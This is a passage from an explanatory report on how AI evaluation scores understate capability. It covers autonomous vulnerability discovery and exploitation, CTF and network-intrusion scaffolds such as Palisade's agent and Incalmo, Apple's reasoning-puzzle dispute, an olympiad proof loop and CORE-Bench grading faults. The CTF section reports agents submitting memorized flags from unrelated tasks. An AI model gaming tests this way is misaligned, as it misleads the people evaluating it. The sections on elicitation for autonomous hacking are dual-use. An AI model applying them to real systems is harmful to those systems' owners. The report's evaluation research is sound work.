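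This comparison somewhat favors the agent, because the fuzzer was a general-purpose one that handles database commands poorly. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The team also didn't report how many runs had failed, so the discovery shows that a 2024 model could find a real flaw, but not how often it would.

By the summer of 2025, Big Sleep was using Google's intelligence on attackers. Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep found another critical SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, in time for Google to stop them from exploiting it.

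### Vulnerability discovery by 2026

Later tests used real code instead of toy programs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, an agent gets the old code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Human experts need about five hours for this kind of work.

An input counts as a success only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. This rule would have ruled out the easy crash in Meta's tests, because a crash unrelated to the repaired flaw would still happen after the repair.

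The best combinations of agent and model, using models from 2025, reproduced known flaws about 20 percent of the time. The older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 1.00 on Meta's small buffer overflow programs, so a perfect score there was a poor guide to performance on real software. Settings still affected the results. When Wang and colleagues turned on extended reasoning, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose only slightly. The agents also found 34 previously unknown flaws, some of them by accident while trying to reproduce old ones.

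By 2026, companies were reporting discoveries on a much larger scale. TelecomTalk's *Google AI Finds Sandbox Escape Bug in Chrome's Codebase* describes how a successor to Naptime and Big Sleep found a flaw in the Chrome browser that had gone unnoticed for 13 years. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a system at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found over 100 serious flaws in two days while investigating stolen company code.

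Mandiant's system looks a lot like a larger version of Naptime. A chain of agents maps the code, gathers the relevant parts, proposes possible flaws and checks them, and several agents judge each proposal separately. A person then has to reproduce every confirmed finding before it counts. Mandiant reports that the system produced tens of thousands of findings over ten months, and that 12 of the flaws it uncovered have received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These two numbers don't give a false-alarm rate, because flaws in a company's private code may never get an entry.

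The effect on security as a whole is harder to measure. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), new CVE entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The entries have no standard label for flaws found by AI, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. Google's researchers judged that half of the flaws AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of the others. They think this is largely because people often point the agents at sensitive infrastructure.

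Newer models have also become better at exploitation, the skill that Meta had set out to measure. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and without human help it built working exploits for eight of the flaws they fixed. It did the same for eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. A patch shows roughly where the flaw was, which makes this easier than finding a new flaw, but the exploits can still be used against the many users who have not yet installed the update.

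Attackers have started to use similar methods. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google found a server running AI agents that compared programs before and after security patches to work out what the patches had fixed, and could launch exploits automatically. Google called it the first observed attack in which an AI system had discovered and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. But developers must have already found and repaired at least some of the flaws the agents targeted.

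## How far did other hacking scores rise without a new model?

GPT-4o's score on one popular set of hacking puzzles rose from 31 to 93 percent when testers improved the agent and allowed more attempts. On simulated company networks, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3 to 37 successes out of 40, but much of that gain came from software that people wrote.

The puzzles are *capture-the-flag* (CTF) tasks. The player receives some files or a deliberately weak program and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. One beginner's task provides a copy of a disk and the name of the file that holds the flag. A flag is too long to guess by luck, and the grader only has to compare the player's answer with it.

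### The first scores on InterCode-CTF

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built InterCode, a system that lets a model run code, see what happens and try again. On database questions, GPT-4's score rose from 9 percent with a single reply to 74 percent with up to ten turns. They then collected 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and called the set InterCode-CTF.

*Language Agents as Hackers*, by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks. It solved 20 of the 33 general tasks but only 20 of the 67 more specialized ones. It never needed more than four turns for a task it solved, and when its first idea failed, it tended to repeat its commands with small changes. The team concluded that language agents were "not able to perform multi-step cybersecurity tasks out-of-the-box". The qualifier "out-of-the-box" is important because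 they had tested only one model, with a simple scaffold and a limit of ten turns.

Google DeepMind used the benchmark in a March 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. Its own list of the tasks DeepMind left out implies a total of 78, but the rate is about 30 percent either way. It adds that DeepMind's agents often had the right action among their options but did not rank it first, in which case extra attempts should help.

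### Palisade's plain agents

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wanted to do for InterCode-CTF what Project Naptime had done for Meta's tests. They dropped 15 tasks, of which 12 needed unavailable internet resources, two required the model to see images, and one had an outdated answer.

They began with a basic agent modeled on the original one. It showed the model only its last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. The logs revealed that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The team made several changes:

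- The model could see everything it had done, with each result cut to 3,500 characters.
- The limit rose from 10 turns to 30 in the final version.
- The test computer came with programs and Python packages that models had tried to use.
- The model gave its commands in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably.
- Before each action, the model wrote down a thought about what to do, a method called *ReAct*. It also made a plan partway through.

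The final agent used GPT-4o for the thoughts and actions and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview for the plan. It solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95 percent. These are the results that help separate the model from the agent:

| Tested by | Model | Agent | Added tools | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Original, 10 turns | No | 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
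| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4 | Basic, 10 turns | No | 1 | 40 of 85 (47%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4 | Basic, 10 turns | No | 10 | 53 of 85 (62%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o | Basic, 10 turns | No | 1 | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o | Basic, 10 turns | No | 10 | 43 of 85 (51%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | o1-preview | Basic, 10 turns | No | 1 | 49 of 85 (58%) |
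| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o | Improved, 30 turns | Yes | 5 | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | Improved, 30 turns | Yes | 5 | 81 of 85 (95%) |

GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in both studies, so its score rose from 40 to 47 percent entirely because the second study used fewer tasks. With the basic agent, the newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4, so a newer model alone can't explain the jump to 95 percent.

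GPT-4o on its own went from solving 26 tasks to solving 79, a gain of 53. Giving the basic agent ten attempts accounts for 17 of these. The improved agent accounts for at least the other 36, since it had only five attempts. Having o1-preview write the plan added two more tasks. Ten attempts raised the score of GPT-4, the model in the original study, to 62 percent, but Turtayev and colleagues give no score for it with the improved agent.

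Removing any one improvement from the best agent did not lower its score much. It solved 81 tasks with all of them, 73 without the fixed format for commands, 77 with only 10 turns, 78 without the added tools, and 78 without a plan. The improvements probably make up for one another's absence, since an agent with 30 turns and five attempts can often find a way around a missing tool. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, the agent still solved 71.

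Turtayev and colleagues consider ReAct their most important change, although they never tested the final agent without it. In the earlier paper *InterCode*, Yang and colleagues found that ReAct raised GPT-3.5's score on database questions from 47 to 59 percent but lowered it on command-line tasks from 47 to 21 percent. Part of that drop may come from different stopping rules, since the simpler agent kept going until the grader reported success, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it had finished.

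Memorization is a more serious worry, because picoCTF's tasks are public. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent sometimes submitting flags from unrelated tasks. On one task, it used a website address from a different task and found that task's flag. They then told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of the nine took only one or two turns, which the researchers attributed to the tasks being easy. They think the models had probably seen part of the benchmark in training.

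Remembered flags can't explain most of the rise, because GPT-4o had the same memory when it scored 31 percent. More turns and attempts do give a model more chances to recall a flag, so it may have solved a few of the 53 extra tasks from memory. The 95 percent score is weak support for the team's claim that language models have surpassed high-school level in hacking, because Yang and colleagues took an average of 3.5 minutes per task when they prepared the benchmark.

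Two of Palisade's comparisons with earlier work are less direct than they look. Turtayev and colleagues contrast their 95 percent with the 29 percent DeepMind reported for Gemini 1.0, a model they didn't test. Given how much GPT-4o improved, DeepMind's score probably understated what Gemini could do, but these results don't show by how much. Turtayev and colleagues also say that their simple design beat *EnIGMA*, an agent with special tools for debugging programs and connecting to servers. EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100 tasks, but Palisade dropped 15 of those tasks from its own test. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its rate on the other 85 was about 85 percent.

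Newer models no longer need the extra attempts. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a page in a public collection of evaluation software, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 90 percent in one run on 78 tasks. The default settings allow three wrong submissions per task. With scores this high, the benchmark is of little use for comparing current models' hacking ability.

### Tools missing from the test computer

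The research group Transluce found another cause of low scores by using Docent, a system that searches agents' logs with AI. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o tried to use software packages that weren't installed on InterCode-CTF's test computer. After they installed the packages, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.6 to 78 percent.

This is a very clear case of an understated score, because the model and the tasks stayed the same and the packages contain no answers. The gain is larger than in Palisade's experiment, where removing the added tools lowered the score by 3 of 85 tasks, or 3.5 points. The five attempts in Palisade's setup may have made that drop smaller.

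The fault existed even though Yang and colleagues had checked every task by solving it again on the test computer. They already knew a solution and had installed what it needed. Their check showed that each task was possible, but a model that chose another reasonable method could still lack the tools it needed.

### What can $36 of computing buy?

Palisade's researchers read the logs and improved the agent by hand. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an agent could improve without expert help. The agent used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, in an existing hacking scaffold with up to 20 turns per attempt. The study left out 10 impossible tasks from InterCode-CTF, set aside 54 for practice and tested the agent on the remaining 36. The agent solved 58 percent of these on a single attempt.

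They then allowed 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, which cost less than $36. They compared five ways to spend the time:

| Method | What changes | Same model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts again after a failure | Yes |
| More turns | Each attempt can last longer | Yes |
| Prompt revision | The model reads its failed attempt and adds advice to the next prompt | Yes |
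| Workflow revision | The model redesigns the agent's steps, using practice tasks to compare designs | Yes |
| Self-training | The researchers train the model on its own successes from the practice tasks | No |

The best result raised the score from 58 percent to at least 81 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent, or about eight more of the 36 tasks. Prompt revision worked best, beating simple retries even though it needed only one extra reply from the model between attempts. As Faghih and colleagues also found, pass@k on a fixed prompt can understate what a model can do.

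Some of the gain comes from comparing several attempts with one, which is fair where an attacker can retry. But the researchers picked the best setting for each method by its score on the test tasks, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new tasks. Its exact size is also uncertain because there were only 36 tasks.

Trying again also isn't always possible. A login page, for example, may lock an account after several failures. Wei and colleagues found that when only the first attempt counts, a small computing budget improved results much less. Workflow revision and self-training can raise the chance of success on a first attempt, but they take more computing because the agent has to practice beforehand. After longer self-training on just 33 successful attempts, the model's answers also became less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

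More turns eventually stopped helping too, often because the agent kept issuing the same command. Wei and colleagues recommend that safety testers raise the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and that they show it has. They compared seven earlier evaluations. OpenAI counted the best of 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic the best of 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of the seven let the agent revise its prompts or its workflow, though an attacker could do both for little money.

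### Networks of many computers

A CTF task usually involves one computer, but intruders in a company often have to get through several to reach anything valuable. To test agents on this kind of attack, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. An agent succeeded on a network if it obtained at least one important file or machine in any of five trials of up to 75 minutes each.

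The best existing agent succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. It was Claude Sonnet 4 with an ordinary command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert. Across the models tested with this setup, 47 to 90 percent of the commands were irrelevant to the goal, and many of the relevant ones contained mistakes. The record of earlier commands also grew very long. In one run, a single command returned over 30,000 characters of file names.

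Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses among five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network, and code written by people carries out the task. Other programs keep track of what the agent has found and can suggest where to go next. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five trials. It obtained every important file or machine in only 9 networks.

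To see which part mattered, the researchers ran further tests with 10 models on 10 of the networks. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made ones, no model succeeded on any network. Mistakes in writing commands were therefore only part of the problem, because the models also failed to combine correct small steps into a working whole. Removing access to the tracking programs did less harm, with each model succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

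When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the planning and also carried out all the broad tasks, Incalmo failed on all three networks tested. Sonnet 4 gave similar results. When a model carried out only one kind of task and code handled the rest, Incalmo could still succeed, depending on the task.

The 3 out of 40 was therefore a reasonable measure of what Sonnet 4 could do alone with a command line. It understated the model's ability to choose sensible next steps, although Incalmo's suggestions helped with that too. The 37 out of 40 is a combined score for Sonnet 4 and Incalmo, whereas on InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o still wrote and ran its own commands after Palisade improved the agent. The combined score still matters for assessing the danger, because attackers can use the same software, which Singer and colleagues have published. Successful attacks cost at most $15 in model fees.

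These networks had no defenders, and every weakness in them was already publicly known, so even the combined score is weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that newer models could carry out attacks on simulated networks using standard tools. This improvement came from the newer models, not from better testing of Sonnet 4.

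## Did reasoning models fail at long puzzles and olympiad problems?

Reasoning models did fail at long puzzles, and the best-known rebuttal explains little of the failure. On olympiad problems, however, low scores understated what the models could do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the same model reportedly solved five of the six problems when a program prompted it to check and correct its own proofs.

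### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple published a negative result that newspapers picked up within days. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another of three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | About 8 discs (255 moves) |
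| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue counters along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with n | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

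The team focused on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and compared each with a counterpart that doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model had tools. A simulator played through the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models also started writing less, even though most of their token budget was unused. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering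 fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Did the models run out of room?

In the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

To move the largest of n discs, a player must first move the other n − 1 discs onto the spare peg, and later move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one (1, 3, 7, 15), so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves. Apple prompted models to write each move as three numbers, such as [1, 0, 2] for moving disc 1 from peg 0 to peg 2. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move.

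| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The limit makes a correct answer impossible with 13 or more discs. It may also matter at 12, because the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and one draft plus one final copy of the 12-disc solution takes 81,900 tokens. But the models were already failing at eight discs, where the limit leaves room to write out the whole solution 25 times. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disc puzzles and almost none with nine.

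The output limit therefore can't explain the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12 from a revised version of their paper, and the collapse remained. They also point out that the first mistake usually came early. With eight discs, it was typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 required. A model whose only problem was the output limit would have made correct moves until its output stopped.

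Lawsen's first version had seemed to fit the data much better. In it, Lawsen assumed that models would write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. That would have put the limit at six or seven discs, about where the models started to fail. Commenters pointed out that models don't write out the full list at every step. The first version also gave the allowance as five tokens per move, but its formulas used ten.

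The corrected version puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs and acknowledges that accuracy fell well before that. It attributes the earlier drop to the models ending their answers before reaching the limit, and quotes output from someone else's test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Some long answers probably did end this way, but stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves near the start of a 255-move solution.

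The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took this as a sign that the Apple paper's critics had no real answer. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that Apple's conclusions still looked "basically correct". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, noted that the reply still contained valid criticisms of Apple's paper, including that one puzzle was impossible to solve.

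Later tests also suggest that output length wasn't the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached that limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four discs. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

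### How sudden was the collapse?

Some of the collapse comes from the scoring. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a mistake on every move and solves the seven-disc puzzle half the time. It must then get about 99.5 percent of its moves right. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve the eight-disc puzzle 25 percent of the time, the nine-disc puzzle 6 percent and the ten-disc puzzle 0.4 percent.

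Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that random sampling causes more mistakes in longer answers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it collapsed at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that random sampling didn't cause the collapse, but a model can still make mistakes at temperature zero.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in a row with 10 discs but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. Its moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, even early on, so Apple did find a weakness beyond the greater chance of a mistake in a longer answer.

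### Is writing a program the same task?

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, pointed out that a model that can't list over 32,000 moves in the required format can immediately write a program that does. He asked why anyone should judge the model without tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code.

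Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models have probably seen programs for well-known puzzles in training. They compare their test to an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out. Their point about training seems right for Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise. A correct program shows that the model knows the method, but it is weak evidence that the model could devise a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

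Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves, so high scores for programs don't show that the scores for listing moves were too low. Together, the results suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out the steps reliably. Anyone who just needs the puzzle solved can ask for the program, and would greatly underestimate what the models could do for them if they relied on Apple's scores.

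### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. Under the puzzle's rules, a three-person boat can take at most five pairs across. Apple used that boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and the grader marked every answer to them wrong.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth move. The impossible puzzles made the collapse look more extensive than the evidence supported, but removing them doesn't raise any of the scores on the solvable puzzles.

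Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only puzzles that have a solution, with ten attempts at each. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. This puzzle is easier than its length suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. No actor is ever separated from their agent, and moving 100 pairs this way takes 2 × 98 + 1 = 197 crossings. With three seats, this method makes no progress, and Gemini did worst with four and five pairs.

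Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for the puzzles with two and three pairs. This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning models in general fail at such small puzzles. But Gemini wasn't one of the models Apple tested, so its success doesn't show that the scores for Claude and DeepSeek were too low.

The Blocks World test may also have been flawed, because Apple's prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves but the grader accepted any valid sequence. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions might have spent effort on shortening its solution for no extra credit. He didn't test whether a different instruction would have helped.

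Apple's narrower claim holds up well. Without tools, these models couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures, even when given the algorithm. The evidence for "fundamental barriers" is much weaker. It comes from four puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues themselves call a narrow slice of reasoning, and Gemini's results on River Crossing show that difficulty depends heavily on the puzzle and the model.

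### The olympiad score

A month after Apple's paper, reasoning models did badly on a very different test, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each, and every answer requires a full proof. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out, before the solutions can get into training data.

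For *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), experts draw up a marking scheme for proofs, and two judges independently mark each solution without knowing which model wrote it. This is a much more careful way of marking than the automated text matching that had mismarked DROP answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 percent, or about 13 of the 42 points. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for the judges to mark. This was already more help than most of the models in earlier cases got at first.

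Some observers thought the models were close to doing better. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* calls the results "not half bad" in substance. It also recalls an earlier prediction about the US olympiad that March, when no model did well at first. Epoch AI had judged that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed and minor improvements could be enough.

### How Huang and Yang's loop works

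Huang and Yang built a scaffold that has the same model write, check and correct a proof:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigor and tells it to offer a partial result if it can't find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, the model acts as an examiner and lists every fault it finds.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
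5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

The examiner's prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps, where a step may be true but needs more justification. One of its examples of a critical error is concluding that A − C > B − D because A > B and C > D. If A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 1, this would mean that 2 is greater than 3.

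Repeating the check helps because the examiner sometimes misses errors. If it missed a particular error one time in five, five independent checks would all miss it only about one time in 3,000. The real risk is probably higher, since the same model writes and checks the proof and may miss the same error each time.

The loop also lets the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Huang and Yang found that those drafts were poor but improved clearly in step 2, when the model had another 32,768 tokens. Unlike in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, the token limit was restricting the model's performance.

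Huang and Yang give no price for their runs. A proof that passes its first review needs at least seven requests: a draft, an improvement and five checks. Seven requests allow up to about 229,000 tokens of reasoning. With the same limit per request, MathArena's 32 solutions would allow over a million, so a single successful pass could be cheaper than the method that scored 31.6 percent. But Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem, and each run could include many corrections, so the total cost may have been much higher.

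### Were the higher scores right?

In their first report, in July 2025, Huang and Yang gave Gemini hints on two of the five problems it solved. They suggested mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry, which turns a diagram into coordinates and equations, for Problem 2. These hints are quite general, but choosing an approach is part of solving an olympiad problem, and MathArena had given no such help in its test. The three problems Gemini solved without hints would have earned it 21 points, or 50 percent, still well above 31.6 percent.

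Huang and Yang later removed the hints without changing anything else in the program, and Gemini solved both problems at a higher computing cost. They then got the same five solutions from two other models. The table gives the scores in percent:

| Competition | Model | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6 | 85.7 |
| IMO 2025 | Grok 4 | 21.4 | 85.7 |
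| IMO 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.1 | 85.7 |
| University competition (IMC) 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7 | 94.5 |

Five full solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3 percent. The reported 85.7 percent is 36 points, so it apparently includes one point for partial work on Problem 6.

MathArena's judges marked the IMO answers in the "without" column, but Huang and Yang report no outside marks for their own proofs. As evidence, they printed the proofs in full, so other mathematicians can check them. Google's gold-medal result that month had stronger backing because the IMO certified its 35 points, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). But that score came from an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a different system from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

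MathArena provided the independent check that the IMO result lacked by running Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The model's score rose from 57.7 to 94.5 percent, which would have moved it from 92nd to 3rd place among 434 human participants. Huang and Yang released their code before the competition, so they couldn't have adjusted the loop to suit its problems.

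The earlier score clearly understated what Gemini could do. The weights stayed the same, and the model had no web search, code or answer key. The loop added a procedure and more computing, but Gemini wrote the proofs and found the mistakes in them. Incalmo contributed much more in the network attacks, where software written by people carried out the steps.

MathArena continued to publish the scores of models working without the loop. Balunovic and colleagues still put the best IMO result at slightly under 40 percent in a version of their paper that included GPT-5, and wrote of "significant room for improvement". That figure is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how many olympiad problems those models could solve.

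Even with the loop, all three models failed on Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid while leaving certain squares uncovered. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that each tile had to lie entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be on the left in one row and on the right in another.

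## Why did one model score 42 percent and then 95 percent on the same benchmark?

About two thirds of the rise came from running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different scaffold, and the rest came from repairs to the benchmark. But when the benchmark's makers compared the two scaffolds again in 2026, on repaired tasks, Opus 4.5 did nearly as well in the old one, which makes it harder to say what caused the low first score.

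### What CORE-Bench Hard tests

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents can rerun published research. It used 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences whose code already ran on CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code, and kept 45 of them for testing. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code, data and a README file with instructions. It has to install the software the code depends on, work out which commands to run, run them, and answer questions about the output.

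A question might ask for a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training, or for a correlation shown in a plot of kitchen air quality. Each paper has one to eight questions, and the agent passes the task only if it answers all of them correctly.

Using AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, GPT-4o first solved 6.7 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Siegel and colleagues then spent a few days improving the scaffold, mostly by reading logs of failed practice runs. They added a check on the format of the answer file and hints such as installing all the required software before running anything. GPT-4o solved 21 percent with the resulting scaffold, CORE-Agent, which was therefore already a successful attempt at better elicitation. The researchers expected stronger models to need fewer adjustments of this kind.

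### From 19 tasks to 42

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a project that runs many agents on many benchmarks with the same evaluation harness. For CORE-Bench, the project's Princeton team used a rebuilt CORE-Agent that let them swap models. Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with this agent in late November 2025. It scored 33 percent with the team's general-purpose scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

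Days later, Nicholas Carlini, who had built the Lichess chess bot and now worked at Anthropic, ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming. He also found mistakes in the grading. Anthropic had an interest in a higher score, but the Princeton team spent three days checking his results before it published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The percentages on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to these counts:

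| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks solved | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 19 of 45 | 42.2 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 35 of 45 | 77.8 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5 |

The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks with grading faults and judged all of them correct. It also removed one task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

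Opus 4.5 originally failed ten tasks in Claude Code. Turning eight failures into passes and removing a ninth would leave one failure, but the team reports two. Either Opus 4.5 had originally passed the task that the team removed, or the grader had already accepted one of the eight answers. In both cases, Opus 4.5 passes 42 of 44 tasks.

The new scaffold added about 36 points and the corrections about 18. The split might change if the team had also corrected the CORE-Agent run by hand, since some of its right answers may have been marked wrong for the same reasons. But even if that run had answered all eight regraded tasks correctly, its score would have risen only to about 60 percent, and the scaffold would still account for about 35 points.

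Claude Code's run cost $87, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent, so higher spending doesn't explain its better score. Nor did Opus 4.5 simply need to reason for longer, because neither of the leaderboard's two runs at a high reasoning setting scored above 42 percent.

### How a correct answer can fall outside the interval

Some papers' code gives a slightly different result each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent *prediction interval*. This is the range in which a further run should land 95 percent of the time:

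mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

*n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier that depends on *n*. For three runs, *t* is about 4.30, so the margin on each side is about five standard deviations.

If the three runs give accuracies of 80, 81 and 82 percent, the mean is 81 and the standard deviation is 1, so the grader accepts anything from about 76 to 86. If all three runs give 96.124991, the standard deviation and the margin are both zero, so the grader accepts only that exact number and fails an agent that runs the code perfectly but reports 96.12.

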